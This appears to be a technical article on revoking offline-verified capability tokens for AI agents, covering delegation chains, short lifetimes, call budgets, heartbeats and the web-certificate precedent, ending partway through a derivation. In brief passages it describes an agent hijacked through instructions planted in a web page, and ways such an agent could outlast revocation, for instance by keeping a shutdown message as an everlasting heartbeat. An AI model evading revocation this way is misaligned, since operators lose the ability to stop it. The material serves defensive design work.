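# Revoking AI agent capabilities that are verified offline

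## What an offline-verified capability is, and what revoking it means

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, such as tools for reading files, querying databases or changing code. The services behind those tools usually require proof of permission before they act. A capability token is one such proof, a signed statement that its holder may perform named actions, within stated limits, until a stated time. In offline verification, a service checks the signature with a public key it already stores, so it doesn't need to contact the token's issuer. This is quick and works between organisations that share no systems. It also makes permission hard to revoke quickly, because a service that never contacts the issuer may keep accepting a token after it has been revoked.

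For example, a company might run an orchestrating agent, which splits a job into parts and hands them to other agents. At 09:02 the orchestrating agent gives a coding agent a token that lets it write only to the company website's code repository until 09:32. At 09:10 the operator, the person answerable for the system, sees the coding agent overwriting pages it had no reason to touch and decides to stop it. The firm that hosts the repository hasn't been told about this decision. The token still has a valid signature and twenty-two minutes left, so the firm keeps accepting the agent's writes. The exposure window is the time after a revocation decision during which some verifier may still accept the capability. Revoking an offline-verified capability means closing that window, so the operator's decision takes full effect only once every verifier that might accept the token refuses it.

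How to revoke AI agents' capabilities is still unsettled. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency, lists how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys among its open questions. In a comment to the agency a month later, the OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry body for identity standards, described "weak revocation paths" as a failure of trust governance rather than of token formats or encryption.

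### Issuer, holder and verifier

The issuer signs the first token. In the example, the issuer is the company's authorization server, which decides what each program may do. The holder is the agent that has a token and the private key that matches a public key named in the token. The verifier is the service that checks the token and permits or refuses the action, which in the example is the repository host. A signer uses a private key to produce a digital signature, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. The host stores the issuer's public key in advance as its trust anchor.

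A holder can pass authority on by signing a further token for another agent. The new token can carry no more authority than the holder's own, and giving it less is called attenuation. Because the holder signs the new token on its own machine without contacting anyone, the issuer has no record of the derived tokens, and an operator who wants to revoke them may not know how many exist.

Tokens in agent systems also pass through places where other software can read them, such as a model's context, tool output and messages between agents. If having the token's text were enough to use it, anyone who copied it could do so. Proof of possession guards against this by requiring the holder to sign each call with its private key. The verifier checks that signature against the public key in the token.

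### Checking a chain of three tokens

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) combines these parts in a format for OAuth, the framework many web services use to grant software limited access. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), dated 15 June 2026. Niyikiza submitted it as an individual, so it has no standing as a standard, and it expires on 17 December 2026 unless a new version replaces it. Niyikiza's company, Tenuo, provides a working implementation.

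Suppose the coding agent passes part of its job to a third agent, which only updates the changelog, the file that lists recent changes. The delegation chain then has three tokens. The first two have the same lifetimes as in the draft's example.

| Holder | Signer | What the token permits | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrating agent | Issuer | Write any file in the website or billing repository; read files | 09:00 to 10:00 |
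| Coding agent | Orchestrating agent | Write any file in the website repository | 09:02 to 09:32 |
| Changelog agent | Coding agent | Write one file, the changelog, in the website repository | 09:05 to 09:15 |

The changelog agent sends all three tokens with its call, and the host starts with the root, which is the issuer's token. The host checks the token's signature against its trust anchor. It then checks that the token has not expired, that the issue time is no more than 30 seconds (the recommended tolerance) ahead of the host's clock, and that the token's total lifetime is under a cap the host sets. Niyikiza recommends a cap of at most 90 days, and much shorter lifetimes in practice.

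Each token then supplies the key for checking the next. The root token contains the orchestrating agent's public key, which the host uses to check the signature on the coding agent's token. That token contains the coding agent's public key, which the host uses to check the signature on the changelog agent's token. The host therefore needs only one stored key to verify a chain of agents it has never encountered.

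Each derived token also contains a hash of its parent, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the parent changes. The hash prevents a swap that signatures alone would allow. If the orchestrating agent held two root tokens for separate jobs, both allowing it to write to the website, the same key would have signed for both jobs. Someone could then present a token derived under one job beneath the other job's root. An agent whose job the operator had cancelled could keep writing to the website under the job that was still running. Niyikiza lists "revocation ancestry" among the things that such a swap would alter.

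Next comes the narrowing. Write C(T) for the set of calls, tool and arguments together, that a token T permits. The host has to establish that

C(changelog agent's token) ⊆ C(coding agent's token) ⊆ C(root token).

The host cannot list every possible call, so it compares the tokens rule by rule. A single permitted value may replace a list that contains it, and a numerical range may replace a wider one. The host refuses any pairing that is not expressly allowed. In the example, the root token lists two repositories, the coding agent's token names one of them, and the changelog agent's token adds a fixed file path where its parent allowed any path. The host also checks that no token expires later than its parent and that every token in the chain is still current. No token derived from the coding agent's token can therefore remain valid after 09:32.

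Last, the host checks the call itself by confirming that the changelog agent's token covers this tool with these arguments. It then checks the holder's signature over a small record that contains the token's identifier, the tool's name, the full arguments and the time, which must be within about 30 seconds of the host's clock. Because a write has lasting effects, Niyikiza also requires the host to remember the identifiers of proofs it has accepted, so that nobody can replay one. If every check passes, the host performs the write.

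Revocation is hard because this procedure uses only inputs from the agent and the host. The agent supplies the tokens, the call and the proof of possession. The host supplies the time, its trust anchors and its memory of used proofs. If an agent keeps presenting the same tokens with fresh proofs, the host keeps accepting them until a token expires or somebody removes the issuer's key from the host. The operator's decision at 09:10 causes neither. Any other revocation method has to give the verifier some further input, which Niyikiza leaves to other documents, arguing that the loss of control over individual tokens is "inherent in the verification model".

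Other individual drafts have a similar structure. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) has the verifier check that every link has a narrower scope than its parent and expires no later. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) uses the same parent hash and adds a revocation step in which the verifier checks a stored list of cancelled tokens.

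### Macaroons and Biscuit

The technique is older than AI agents. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced macaroons, credentials that a holder can restrict and pass on without contacting the service that issued them. Macaroons use chained HMACs, which are checksums that only someone with a secret key can compute or check. This works well inside one organisation, but verifying macaroons across organisations requires sharing the key, and any verifier that has the key can also create tokens. Biscuit, now an Eclipse Foundation project, also lets holders restrict tokens offline, but it uses public-key signatures and a logic language for the restrictions. Biscuit was not designed to solve revocation either. Documentation for an older release of its library lists revocation as a non-goal that "requires external state management".

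The move to public keys had a drawback, which Neil Madden raised on the OAuth mailing list the day the June draft appeared. When a holder adds a restriction to a macaroon, the old checksum is removed, so the recipient cannot recover the broader credential. In the new format, the broader tokens are sent with the narrow one and stay valid. The draft's author, signing as Niki (2026), replied that this was deliberate, because an orchestrating agent often makes several narrow tokens for different helpers while it continues to use its own. A helper cannot use its parent's token without the parent's private key, which addresses Madden's worry about replay as long as that key stays secret.

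### The online alternative

Revocation can take effect immediately if the verifier checks with the issuer every time a token is used. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised a way to do this. The verifier sends the token to the issuer's server, which returns a record whose main field, "active", is true or false. If an operator cancels a token at 09:10, any check after that returns false.

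Designers of agent systems have several reasons to avoid the call. Each query adds a delay, and an agent may use tools in rapid succession. If the issuer's server goes down, every service that depends on its answers must either stop work or accept tokens unchecked. Token exchange, a related OAuth mechanism, increases this dependence because an agent must contact the server each time it passes on a narrower token. The call is also harder to make across organisations. Richer requires verifiers to authenticate themselves before they query, to stop attackers from using the server to find valid tokens, so a repository host that serves a thousand companies would need working credentials with a thousand issuers.

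The web has already tried online checking on a very large scale. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) let a browser check with a certificate authority whether a website's certificate was still valid. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, since each query revealed to the authority which site a given internet address was visiting. The other reason was the burden of running the service, which handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak earlier that year. The CA/Browser Forum, which sets the rules for web certificates, had already voted in August 2023 to make OCSP optional and short-lived certificates possible (Feisty Duck, *The Slow Death of OCSP*).

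This experience only partly applies to agents. A company's agents may deal with a few dozen services rather than billions of browsers, and inside one company the issuer may be entitled to see every use of a token. Online checking can be the better choice there. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, an individual draft of July 2026, builds on online checking and centres on a "Delegation Server" that takes part in each delegation. Asor treats that design and the offline one as complementary, differing only in "whether a server is in the path".

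Even with online checking, a verifier can accept a revoked token. Richer allows a verifier to store the issuer's answer for a while to reduce traffic, but warns that the token may be revoked in the meantime. A verifier that reuses answers for five minutes can accept a revoked token for up to five minutes. For highly sensitive settings, Richer advises storing nothing and accepting the extra traffic.

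### How disconnected the verifier is

"Offline" covers three situations, and they differ greatly once somebody wants to revoke something.

Some verifiers never connect to an outside network. A controller in an air-gapped plant, for example, has only its stored keys and its clock. Revocation news reaches it only if a person carries the news in, so operators must rely almost entirely on expiry. But short lifetimes are hardest to manage at these sites. Niyikiza accepts that edge, embedded and air-gapped systems may need longer ones, which give a thief more time to use a stolen key.

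Other verifiers, such as a ship or a delivery robot, are connected some of the time. They can receive revocation updates whenever the link returns, so their exposure window depends on the longest gap between contacts. An attacker who can cut or jam the link can lengthen that gap.

The repository host in the example is online all day and can fetch data between requests, but it makes no call to the issuer while a request is waiting. "Offline" here describes only how the verifier handles a request. *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026), an individual draft with experimental status, addresses verifiers of this kind. The verifier reads revocation status from a stored, signed list, must not fetch a new list during the authorization decision, and must refuse the request if the list is missing or has expired. The exposure window can be as short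 as the interval between fetches plus the time the issuer needs to publish. Asor points out that a verifier may still honour a revoked token until it fetches the update, and requires each deployment to document the trade-off.

A claim that a system "supports offline revocation" is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which of these verifiers the system has. A method that works within seconds for the repository host may not work for the air-gapped plant.

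### Four reasons to revoke

What the verifier has to refuse depends on why the operator is revoking the capability, and a remedy for one case can be useless or needlessly destructive in another.

In the opening case, the coding agent misbehaves, perhaps because an attacker planted instructions in a web page it read, or perhaps because it misunderstood its task. It has its own key and a genuine token, and every signature is valid. The token's limits keep it out of the billing repository, but anything it does within those limits passes the checks. Coetzee says the scheme offers no defence against an agent that has authority for a harmful action "and does exactly that". The operator needs verifiers to refuse everything the agent holds, across all its jobs. The orchestrating agent must also stop giving it new tokens, and somebody has to halt the program itself. Cancelling only the changelog agent's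 token would achieve little, because the coding agent could sign another one a second later.

A stolen holder key looks similar to the verifier but requires a different response. The agent is behaving properly while a thief uses its authority from another machine, so halting the agent does not stop the thief. Verifiers must refuse the key, and the agent needs a new key with new tokens. Verifiers must check the whole chain for the stolen key, not only the last token, because the thief can derive a token for a second key and present that. They also cannot rely on dates to spare the tokens that the honest agent signed before the theft. The signer writes the issue time, and the verifier can check only that it is no earlier than the parent's and not in the future, so a thief signing at 09:20 can date a token 09:03.

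Delegations are often withdrawn when nobody has done anything wrong. The website job finishes early, a customer ends a contract, or a user changes their mind about a request. The operator then wants to cancel only that grant and whatever depends on it. Refusing the coding agent's key would also stop any other job it is doing under a different token. Niyikiza sketches a possible companion specification in which revoking a token invalidates its descendants but leaves the agent's unrelated tokens alone. The parent hash makes this feasible because it identifies the grant each token came from.

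The worst case is theft of the issuer's own key. The thief can create new root tokens with any permissions and fresh identifiers, so cancelling known tokens or waiting for them to expire doesn't help. Operators have to remove the key from every verifier that trusts it, which also invalidates every legitimate token that descends from it.

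## Short lifetimes as the primary means of revocation

In the example, the operator decides at 09:10 to revoke the coding agent's token, which is valid until 09:32. If the repository host doesn't receive notice of the revocation, it will keep accepting the agent's writes until the token expires. Designers therefore use short lifetimes as the main way to revoke offline-verified capabilities and supplement them with other methods.

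### Why only expiry can change the decision

A coding agent asks to write a file at 09:15 in two hypothetical cases. In the first, the agent is working properly and the operator has left it alone. In the second, the operator revoked its token at 09:10, but no message resulting from the revocation has reached the host.

The host's decision depends on the request, its stored data and the time on its clock. All three are the same in both versions, because the agent sends the same tokens with a freshly signed proof of possession, nothing has arrived to change the stored data, and the clock reads 09:15. The host also follows the same procedure, so it either accepts both writes or refuses both. It has to accept the write when the agent is working properly, since the token would otherwise be useless, so it also accepts the write after the revocation.

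The host lacks information that stronger signatures or more careful checking code would not supply. *Vouchsafe* (2026), a preprint on tokens that need no shared infrastructure, presents the same property as a benefit: a fixed set of tokens gives the same result at every verifier. As a result, the surrounding system must either deliver revocations to the verifiers or give tokens limited lifetimes. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) call revocation "extremely hard or even impossible" when the receiver validates everything by itself.

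The clock advances without anyone sending the host anything, so a rule based on the clock can turn acceptance into refusal. However, the signer has to fix that rule before anyone knows whether the agent will misbehave. Expiry is such a rule, so the token stops working at 09:32 in both versions of the morning. This also makes the clock worth attacking, since anyone who can set it back can make an expired token work again.

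### Revoking by refusing to renew

A token expires whether or not the agent holding it has misbehaved. To use expiry for revocation, the signer issues tokens that last much less time than the job and keeps replacing them while the agent is entitled to continue. The operator revokes the agent's authority by telling the signer to stop issuing replacements.

Suppose the coding agent's tokens last five minutes and it requests a new one every 3 minutes 20 seconds, two thirds of the way through each token's lifetime. It receives its first token at 09:02:00 and replacements at 09:05:20 and 09:08:40. At 09:10:00 the operator instructs the orchestrating agent, which signs these tokens, to stop renewing them. The coding agent requests another at 09:12:00 and doesn't receive one. Its last token expires at 09:13:40, and the host refuses the next write, although it was never told of the revocation. The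 exposure window is 3 minutes 40 seconds instead of 22 minutes.

In general, the window is the time left on the newest token plus clock skew. If the host's clock runs 20 seconds behind the signer's, the host accepts the token for 20 seconds too long. Niyikiza's draft allows a tolerance for a token's issue time, but that tolerance does not apply to its expiry. Any grace period a verifier adds after expiry lengthens the window by its full duration, as does any delay in getting the operator's decision to the signer.

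An agent under an attacker's control can request new tokens as often as the signer allows, so it can always hold one with nearly five minutes left. It is therefore safest to assume that the agent will keep its access for the full token lifetime plus clock skew after revocation.

The host can let even a suspect agent deliver its own renewals, because the agent can't forge one without the signer's key. A hijacked agent could discard a notice of its own revocation, but without a renewal, its old token expires.

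*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a preprint on agents that manage cloud systems, applies the same idea. Agents hold no standing cloud credentials. A broker creates a short-lived one for each approved action, unless somebody has revoked the approval. Revoking the approval after that does not cancel the credential, which lasts 900 seconds. Until it expires, only the restrictions on where and how it works limit the damage. Expiry stops only new requests. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token may already have started a job that runs on without checking the token again.

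### Who needs the connection

Short lifetimes mean that the agent needs a working connection to whoever signs its tokens, whereas online checking requires the verifier to have one to the issuer. Rivest (1998), in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?*, recommended this shift for digital certificates, which are signed statements that tie a key to a name or a permission. He argued that the party presenting a certificate can query the issuer just as well as the party checking it, and can reuse the answer elsewhere. The shift also takes work off a busy server that checks certificates. It can reply that the evidence is too old and discard the request, which makes it harder to overwhelm with traffic. Rivest made one exception: a verifier that needs absolutely current information should ask the issuer directly.

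Short-lived tokens work well when the agent is connected and the verifier is isolated. For example, a maintenance agent can fetch a fresh token over the company network and present it to a plant controller that has no outside link. If the agent loses its connection while the verifier still has one, however, the token expires and legitimate work stops, even though the verifier could have confirmed the agent's authority with a single query.

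When the agent and the verifier are both cut off from the issuer, a token works until it expires, even if the operator has revoked it. Consider a ship whose agents run its cargo systems and whose satellite link sometimes fails for up to 12 hours. If the agents renew their tokens after two thirds of the lifetime, a token may have only a third of its lifetime left when the link fails, so guaranteeing 12 hours of work requires a 36-hour token. If they renew every hour, a 13-hour token is enough, because it always has at least 12 hours left. But a revocation made just after the link fails may still take 13 hours to have any effect. In general, with a lifetime L and a renewal interval I, an agent can work through any outage of up to L − I, while a revoked agent can continue for up to L. The maximum exposure therefore can't be shorter than the outage that the agents are guaranteed to survive.

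### What renewal costs

The load on whoever signs the tokens is the number of agents divided by the renewal interval. A thousand agents with 300-second tokens, each renewing after 200 seconds, make 5 requests a second. Cutting the lifetime to 30 seconds and renewing every 20 makes the exposure window ten times shorter but raises the load to 50 requests a second.

Neither figure is large for a modern server. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), a system that issues a signed token for each tool call, took a median of 66.9 microseconds to issue one. At that speed, issuing 50 tokens a second would take about 3 milliseconds of computing time each second. Handling the network traffic, authenticating each request and checking whether the agent is still entitled to a token are likely to take longer. Offline delegation reduces the load further. If the thousand agents work under 20 orchestrating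 agents that sign their tokens locally, only those 20 need to contact the issuer. With 300-second root tokens, that is one request every ten seconds. The operator must then be able to instruct the orchestrating agents as well as the issuer.

Outages are the more serious problem. When an issuer fails, each agent can continue only for the time left on its token, which is between 100 and 300 seconds if tokens last 300 seconds and are renewed at 200. If the agents' renewals are spread evenly, an outage of 200 seconds stops half of them. With 30-second tokens, the first agents stop after 10 seconds and the last after 30. An issuer that takes one minute to restart would therefore interrupt every agent with 30-second tokens but none with 300-second tokens. When the issuer comes back, all thousand agents may ask for tokens at once, so they need to spread out their retries.

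During an outage, an agent with a short-lived token can keep working until the token expires. As the lifetime approaches zero, the system turns into online checking. Whether short-lived tokens or online checking creates more traffic depends on how often agents make calls. If agents renew their tokens every 200 seconds, one that makes ten calls a second renews once per 2,000 calls, where online checking would need 2,000 queries. An agent that makes only one call every ten minutes sends three renewals for each query that online checking would need.

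Subramanian and Sengupta list five-minute tokens as one option but prefer an online check in most cases. They argue that networks are nearly everywhere, so the extra delay is acceptable in exchange for revoking at short notice. They also note that refreshing tokens causes delays too. Their argument is reasonable where the verifier can reach the issuer, but it does not apply to the ship or the isolated plant.

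### How short the lifetimes are in 2026 designs

Designers of agent systems agree that lifetimes should be short, but most of their figures range from seconds to an hour, and one sets a maximum of 90 days. The clearest defaults are in Ardur's *Revocation Model v0.1*, which is the project's own specification rather than a standard. It distinguishes a mission, the overall grant for a job, from the delegation grants made under it.

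| Source | Kind of token | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Niyikiza | Any token, absolute ceiling | 90 days |
| Niyikiza | Root token | As long as the whole task |
| Niyikiza | Last token in the chain | One tool call |
| Ardur | Mission | At most 1 hour |
| Ardur | Delegation grant | At most 5 minutes |
| *Sovereign Execution Broker* | Cloud credential for one approved action | 15 minutes |
| Subramanian and Sengupta | Any token, as one option | About 5 minutes |
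| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | Permission to send money | 30 seconds, one call |

The 90-day ceiling limits mistakes but is not a revocation mechanism. Niyikiza warns that even a root token that lasts 24 hours gives its holder 24 hours of authority, however narrow its permissions are. Ardur requires short lifetimes even where verifiers also check a list of revoked missions, and asks anyone who exceeds the defaults to document why. Neither source supports its numbers with an experiment that compares lifetimes.

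The shortest lifetimes apply only to agents at the end of a delegation chain. Under Ardur's defaults, an agent with a five-minute delegation grant loses its authority within about five minutes after renewal is refused. An orchestrating agent with a one-hour token, however, can keep signing new five-minute tokens for the rest of the hour. If an attacker hijacks that agent, the exposure window is therefore up to an hour. An operator who wants a five-minute window for every agent must also give the root token a five-minute lifetime, which requires the issuer to be available every few minutes.

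The verifier can also limit the token lifetimes it accepts. Rivest argued that the party checking a certificate should decide how recent it must be, because that party bears the risk of a wrong decision. His example was an electronic badge-checker at a sensitive room, which might require evidence of employment no more than a day old even though the company publishes its revocations weekly. The lifetime cap in Niyikiza's draft lets verifiers set such a limit for agents' tokens. A repository host, for example, can set its own cap to ten minutes and refuse any token with a longer lifetime.

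Niyikiza claims that offline verification inherently gives up control over individual tokens. This is correct for a verifier that receives nothing between requests, but the repository host could fetch revocation updates in the background, so giving up that control is a design choice in its case. Short lifetimes still limit the damage if the updates fail to arrive.

### The precedent of web certificates

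Some older systems already used expiry instead of revocation. In *A mighty fortress is our PKI, Part II*, a 2010 mailing-list discussion, Ben Laurie described the approach of DNSSEC, which signs the internet's address records, as "you don't revoke, you time out". Another participant replied that Kerberos, a login system for organisations' networks, does the same with short-lived tickets. Laurie was still uneasy about having no revocation mechanism at all.

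The idea has been tested on a much larger scale on the web. A browser checks a website's certificate against keys it already stores, much as the repository host checks a token. Traditionally, the issuing authority withdrew certificates early by adding them to a certificate revocation list, which it signed and published at intervals. Rivest objected to these lists partly because they make an ordinary certificate's guarantee conditional. The certificate is good until its expiry date, "Unless, of course, you hear that it has been revoked," so the verifier always has to check. Rivest preferred a certificate that is simply good until it expires, with a reasonably short validity period.

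Rivest recognised that issuers might be tempted to make the validity period too long, so he proposed certificates with a guaranteed phase followed by a probable phase, in which a careful verifier might demand a newer certificate. For agents, a host could accept an older token for reading a file but require a fresh one for deleting it. Rivest handled stolen keys separately. A bureau would certify that nobody had reported a key as compromised, and the holder would present that evidence alongside the certificate.

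McDaniel and Rubin (2001) argued in *A response to "Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?"* that several of these objections depended on assumptions about the setting rather than on the lists themselves. They found that lists were the most efficient method in some of the three kinds of environment they analysed, and proposed "revocation on demand", a way to get timely information from lists. Their argument applies well to agents, because one small list may take fewer resources than thousands of renewals where verifiers are connected and revocations are rare. The case for expiry still holds at a verifier that receives no lists.

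Browsers showed how much revocation depends on receiving the revocation information. Most of them used "soft-fail" checking, accepting a certificate when the revocation check got no answer. An attacker who controls the network can block the answer, and the browser then accepts a revoked certificate. ImperialViolet (2014), a blog by an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, equated soft-fail checking with having no revocation checking. Chrome instead received daily lists of some high-value revocations through its update system.

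The industry has since moved towards relying on expiry. Let's Encrypt, which closed its online checking service in 2025, now offers certificates that last 160 hours, a little over six days. Its announcement, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, gives as one reason that revocation is unreliable, which leaves many of those relying on a certificate vulnerable until it expires. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026, industry rules will limit all web certificates to 47 days from 15 March 2029. Let's Encrypt will reduce its own maximum to 45 days by February 2028.

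The change has been slow, and not everybody welcomed it. In *Short-Lived Certificate Ballot*, a 2015 discussion among certificate authorities and browser makers, one participant objected that short-lived certificates without revocation checks would be "an un-revocable class of certificates". The participant accepted that a strong attacker could block live checks, but thought the checks still had some value because blocking them might reveal the attack. Most of Let's Encrypt's certificates still last 90 days. Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* reports that the six-day version is optional and that there is no plan to make it the default. The six-day version suits subscribers who have fully automated their renewals.

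The web is better evidence that agent systems should use short lifetimes for revocation than it is for how short those lifetimes should be. A six-day certificate lasts about 1,900 times as long as a five-minute token. Web servers are online nearly all the time, yet the disruption from failed renewals has kept most certificate lifetimes at 90 days. An agent system that renews every few minutes needs far more reliable automation than most websites have had to build.

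### Limits on the number of operations

Even a five-minute window may be long for a program. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls time-based expiry "ill-suited for high-velocity agents". It recommends credentials that allow a fixed number of operations, so that the effect of a delayed revocation has a predictable limit.

Parakhin (2026) formalizes this in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*. If an agent makes v calls a second and its token has a lifetime of L seconds, it can make up to v × L calls after a revocation. At ten calls a second, a 300-second token allows up to 3,000 calls. If each token instead allows n calls before the agent must ask the issuer for another, an agent that has used k of them when the operator revokes its authority can make only n − k more, and so never more than n, however fast it makes them.

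Parakhin simulated both rules in abstract time steps. An agent that made 100 calls per step made 6,000 unauthorised calls with a 60-step lifetime and 50 with a 50-call limit. The 120-fold difference follows from the chosen settings, since 100 × 60 is 6,000. In a banking scenario with slower agents, the count limit did slightly worse than expiry, averaging 32.3 unauthorised calls against 29.9. Another comparison, in which count limits did 184 times better, used tokens that lasted ten times as long as the simulation, so none could expire. A limit of n calls is tighter than a lifetime of L seconds when the agent makes more than n/L calls a second. For a 50-call limit and a 300-second lifetime, that is one call every six seconds. Many agents work faster than that, so the objection to relying on expiry alone is a serious one.

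The harder problem is that the simulation relies on the agent to count its remaining calls and contact the issuer when none are left. A working agent will do this, but a hijacked one has no reason to. A signed token can state a limit of 50 calls, but it can't record how many the agent has used, because the agent can always present the original token again. A verifier that keeps no record therefore can't tell the fifty-first call from the first.

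The verifier has to store a counter for each token and increase it with every call it accepts. AgentCap works this way. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's gateway can check a token's signature without contacting the issuer, but it also checks the remaining budget against its own current records. A host that already records which proofs have been used, as Niyikiza's draft requires for writes, has much of what it needs to keep such a counter. Like expiry, the counter works offline because it needs no message from the issuer, although it advances with use rather than with time.

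A local counter is not enough when several verifiers accept the same token. If 20 gateways each keep their own count, a 50-call limit allows 1,000 calls. The gateways can share one counter, but then each call needs an online check with a database instead of with the issuer. Alternatively, the issuer can divide the allowance among the gateways or make each token valid at only one of them. This keeps the checks local, but an agent may run out of calls at one gateway while it has plenty left at another.

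Delegation causes a similar problem. An agent with a 50-call token could sign ten tokens for its helpers, each with a limit of 50. None of the ten exceeds its parent's limit, but together they allow 500 calls. To keep the total at 50, the verifier must count each call against the token used and every token above it in the chain.

Count limits also make the renewal load depend on how fast the agents make calls. A thousand agents that each make ten calls a second, with 50 calls per token, need 200 renewals a second, compared with 5 a second for 300-second tokens. With a limit of one call per token, agents must contact the issuer before every call, which brings back the dependence that offline verification was meant to remove. AgentCap issues a token for each call despite this dependence.

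A token with a call budget still needs an expiry time, because otherwise a stolen token with 40 unused calls would remain dangerous indefinitely. Together, the two limits allow at most n calls or v × L calls (with clock skew added to L), whichever is smaller. But neither controls which calls the agent makes. In one AgentCap test, a comparison system with only a lifetime and a call budget let eight calls through before the budget ran out. Parakhin also acknowledges that an attacker could use the remaining calls for the most damaging operations available.

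## Heartbeats for long-lived credentials

With short-lived tokens, the signer has to reissue every agent's full list of permissions every few minutes. Heartbeats separate the permissions from the regular renewal. The credential states what the agent may do and can last for hours, while the heartbeat is a short signed proof, issued at regular intervals, that a parent still authorises its children. The verifier accepts the credential only with a recent heartbeat, so the operator revokes the agent's authority by stopping the heartbeats. As with expiry, the verifier doesn't need to receive a revocation message, because the last heartbeat becomes too old on its own.

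In the running example, the coding agent could hold a token that lasts the whole working day while the orchestrating agent signs a heartbeat every ten seconds. If the operator shuts down the orchestrating agent at 09:10, the repository host starts refusing the coding agent's writes before 09:11, even though the token doesn't expire for hours.

### Leases and hash chains

Rights that lapse unless renewed were first developed for shared files. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) considers computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. A local copy goes out of date as soon as somebody changes the original, so the server gives each computer a lease, which is a promise not to change the file for a fixed time, such as ten seconds, without that computer's approval. If the server can't reach the computer to get approval for a change, it waits for the lease to run out and then makes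 the change. Gray and Cheriton estimated that, for unshared files, ten-second leases would cut the traffic needed for consistency to a tenth of what checking on every read required.

They also described a scheme very close to a heartbeat, for system files that many computers read and few people change. The server periodically broadcasts one message that extends everybody's leases. To change a file, it leaves the lease covering that file out of the next broadcast and waits for the lease to expire. Each computer checks the time itself and stops using its copy when the lease ends. A hijacked agent can't be relied on to do that, so the service that receives its request must check the time.

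Micali (1996), in *Enhanced Certificate Revocation*, proposed a cheaper replacement for certificate revocation lists. The version that Micali, in *NOVOMODO*, later set out uses a one-way hash function H, which is quick to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Suppose an issuer creates a token at 09:00 and divides its life into ten-minute periods. The issuer picks a random secret X₀ and hashes it four times:

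X₁ = H(X₀), X₂ = H(X₁), X₃ = H(X₂), X₄ = H(X₃).

The issuer puts X₄ in the signed token and keeps the other values secret. It releases X₃ at 09:10, X₂ at 09:20 and X₁ at 09:30. At 09:23, two periods have passed, so a verifier that receives the token hashes the agent's latest value twice and checks that the result is X₄. If the operator revokes the token at 09:25, the issuer never releases X₁. From 09:30 the agent needs a value that produces X₄ after three hashes, but its latest value, X₂, produces X₄ after two. The agent would have to reverse H to find X₁, so its access ends at 09:30.

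Each proof is 20 bytes long and needs no signature. Micali suggested that a mobile phone could fetch one each morning and show it to offline verifiers all day. When an issuer revokes a certificate, it also deletes the values it hasn't released, so someone who later breaks into its vault can't make the certificate valid again. Because every certificate has its own chain, the issuer can stop releasing proofs for one certificate without affecting any other.

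### Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) adapts the idea to trees of AI agents. Parent agents, rather than a central issuer, sign the proofs. The paper is a single-author preprint from the security company SentinelOne, dated 20 May 2026.

Every agent has an identity key for signing its own requests. From this key it derives a heartbeat key pair, which it uses only for heartbeats, and a child derivation key. When the orchestrating agent creates the coding agent, it calculates the coding agent's private identity key from its own child derivation key and the coding agent's identifier. It also writes a binding value into the coding agent's credential. This value is a hash of the orchestrating agent's public heartbeat key and the coding agent's identifier, and it stops the coding agent from using another parent's heartbeats.

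The parent divides time into numbered intervals, and Deochake recommends ten seconds for each. In every interval, the parent hashes its public heartbeat key together with the interval number and signs the result. One heartbeat is about 168 bytes and serves all of the parent's children.

When the coding agent wants to write a file, the host sends it a random number. The agent signs that number together with the interval number and the parent's heartbeat signature, then returns its signature with the credential and the heartbeat. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old proof. The host then makes four checks:

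1. The heartbeat's interval number is no more than three behind the current one, which corresponds to a maximum age of 30 seconds.
2. The heartbeat's signature matches the parent's public heartbeat key, which the host stored earlier.
3. The binding value in the credential matches that heartbeat key and the agent's identifier.
4. The agent's signature matches the public key in the credential.

The host needs only its stored key and its clock to run the four checks, but they don't establish that the credential is genuine. The binding value is a hash of public information, so anybody with a fresh heartbeat could write a credential that contains their own public key and a correct binding value, and it would pass. The host must verify a trusted signature on the credential before running them. Deochake's version for OAuth does this by running the ordinary token checks before the heartbeat checks.

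The printed procedure also does not reject heartbeats dated in the future. Deochake reports that the software rejected such heartbeats in tests, so it apparently includes a check that the printed version lacks. Implementers need that check because the design's optional shutdown message is a heartbeat with the highest possible interval number, 2⁶⁴ − 1. Read literally, the printed procedure would let a hijacked agent keep the shutdown message and use it as a heartbeat that never becomes too old to accept.

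### Deriving the 41-second bound

Let h be the heartbeat interval, A the maximum heartbeat age and ε the largest difference between the parent's clock and the verifier's. Deochake proves that a child's exposure window W satisfies

W ≤ A + h + ε.

Suppose the parent stops at time r. Its last heartbeat has the interval number n = ⌊r/h⌋, which is r/h rounded down. When the verifier's clock shows v, the current interval number is ⌊v/h⌋, and the verifier accepts the heartbeat as long as

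⌊v/h⌋ − n ≤ A/h.

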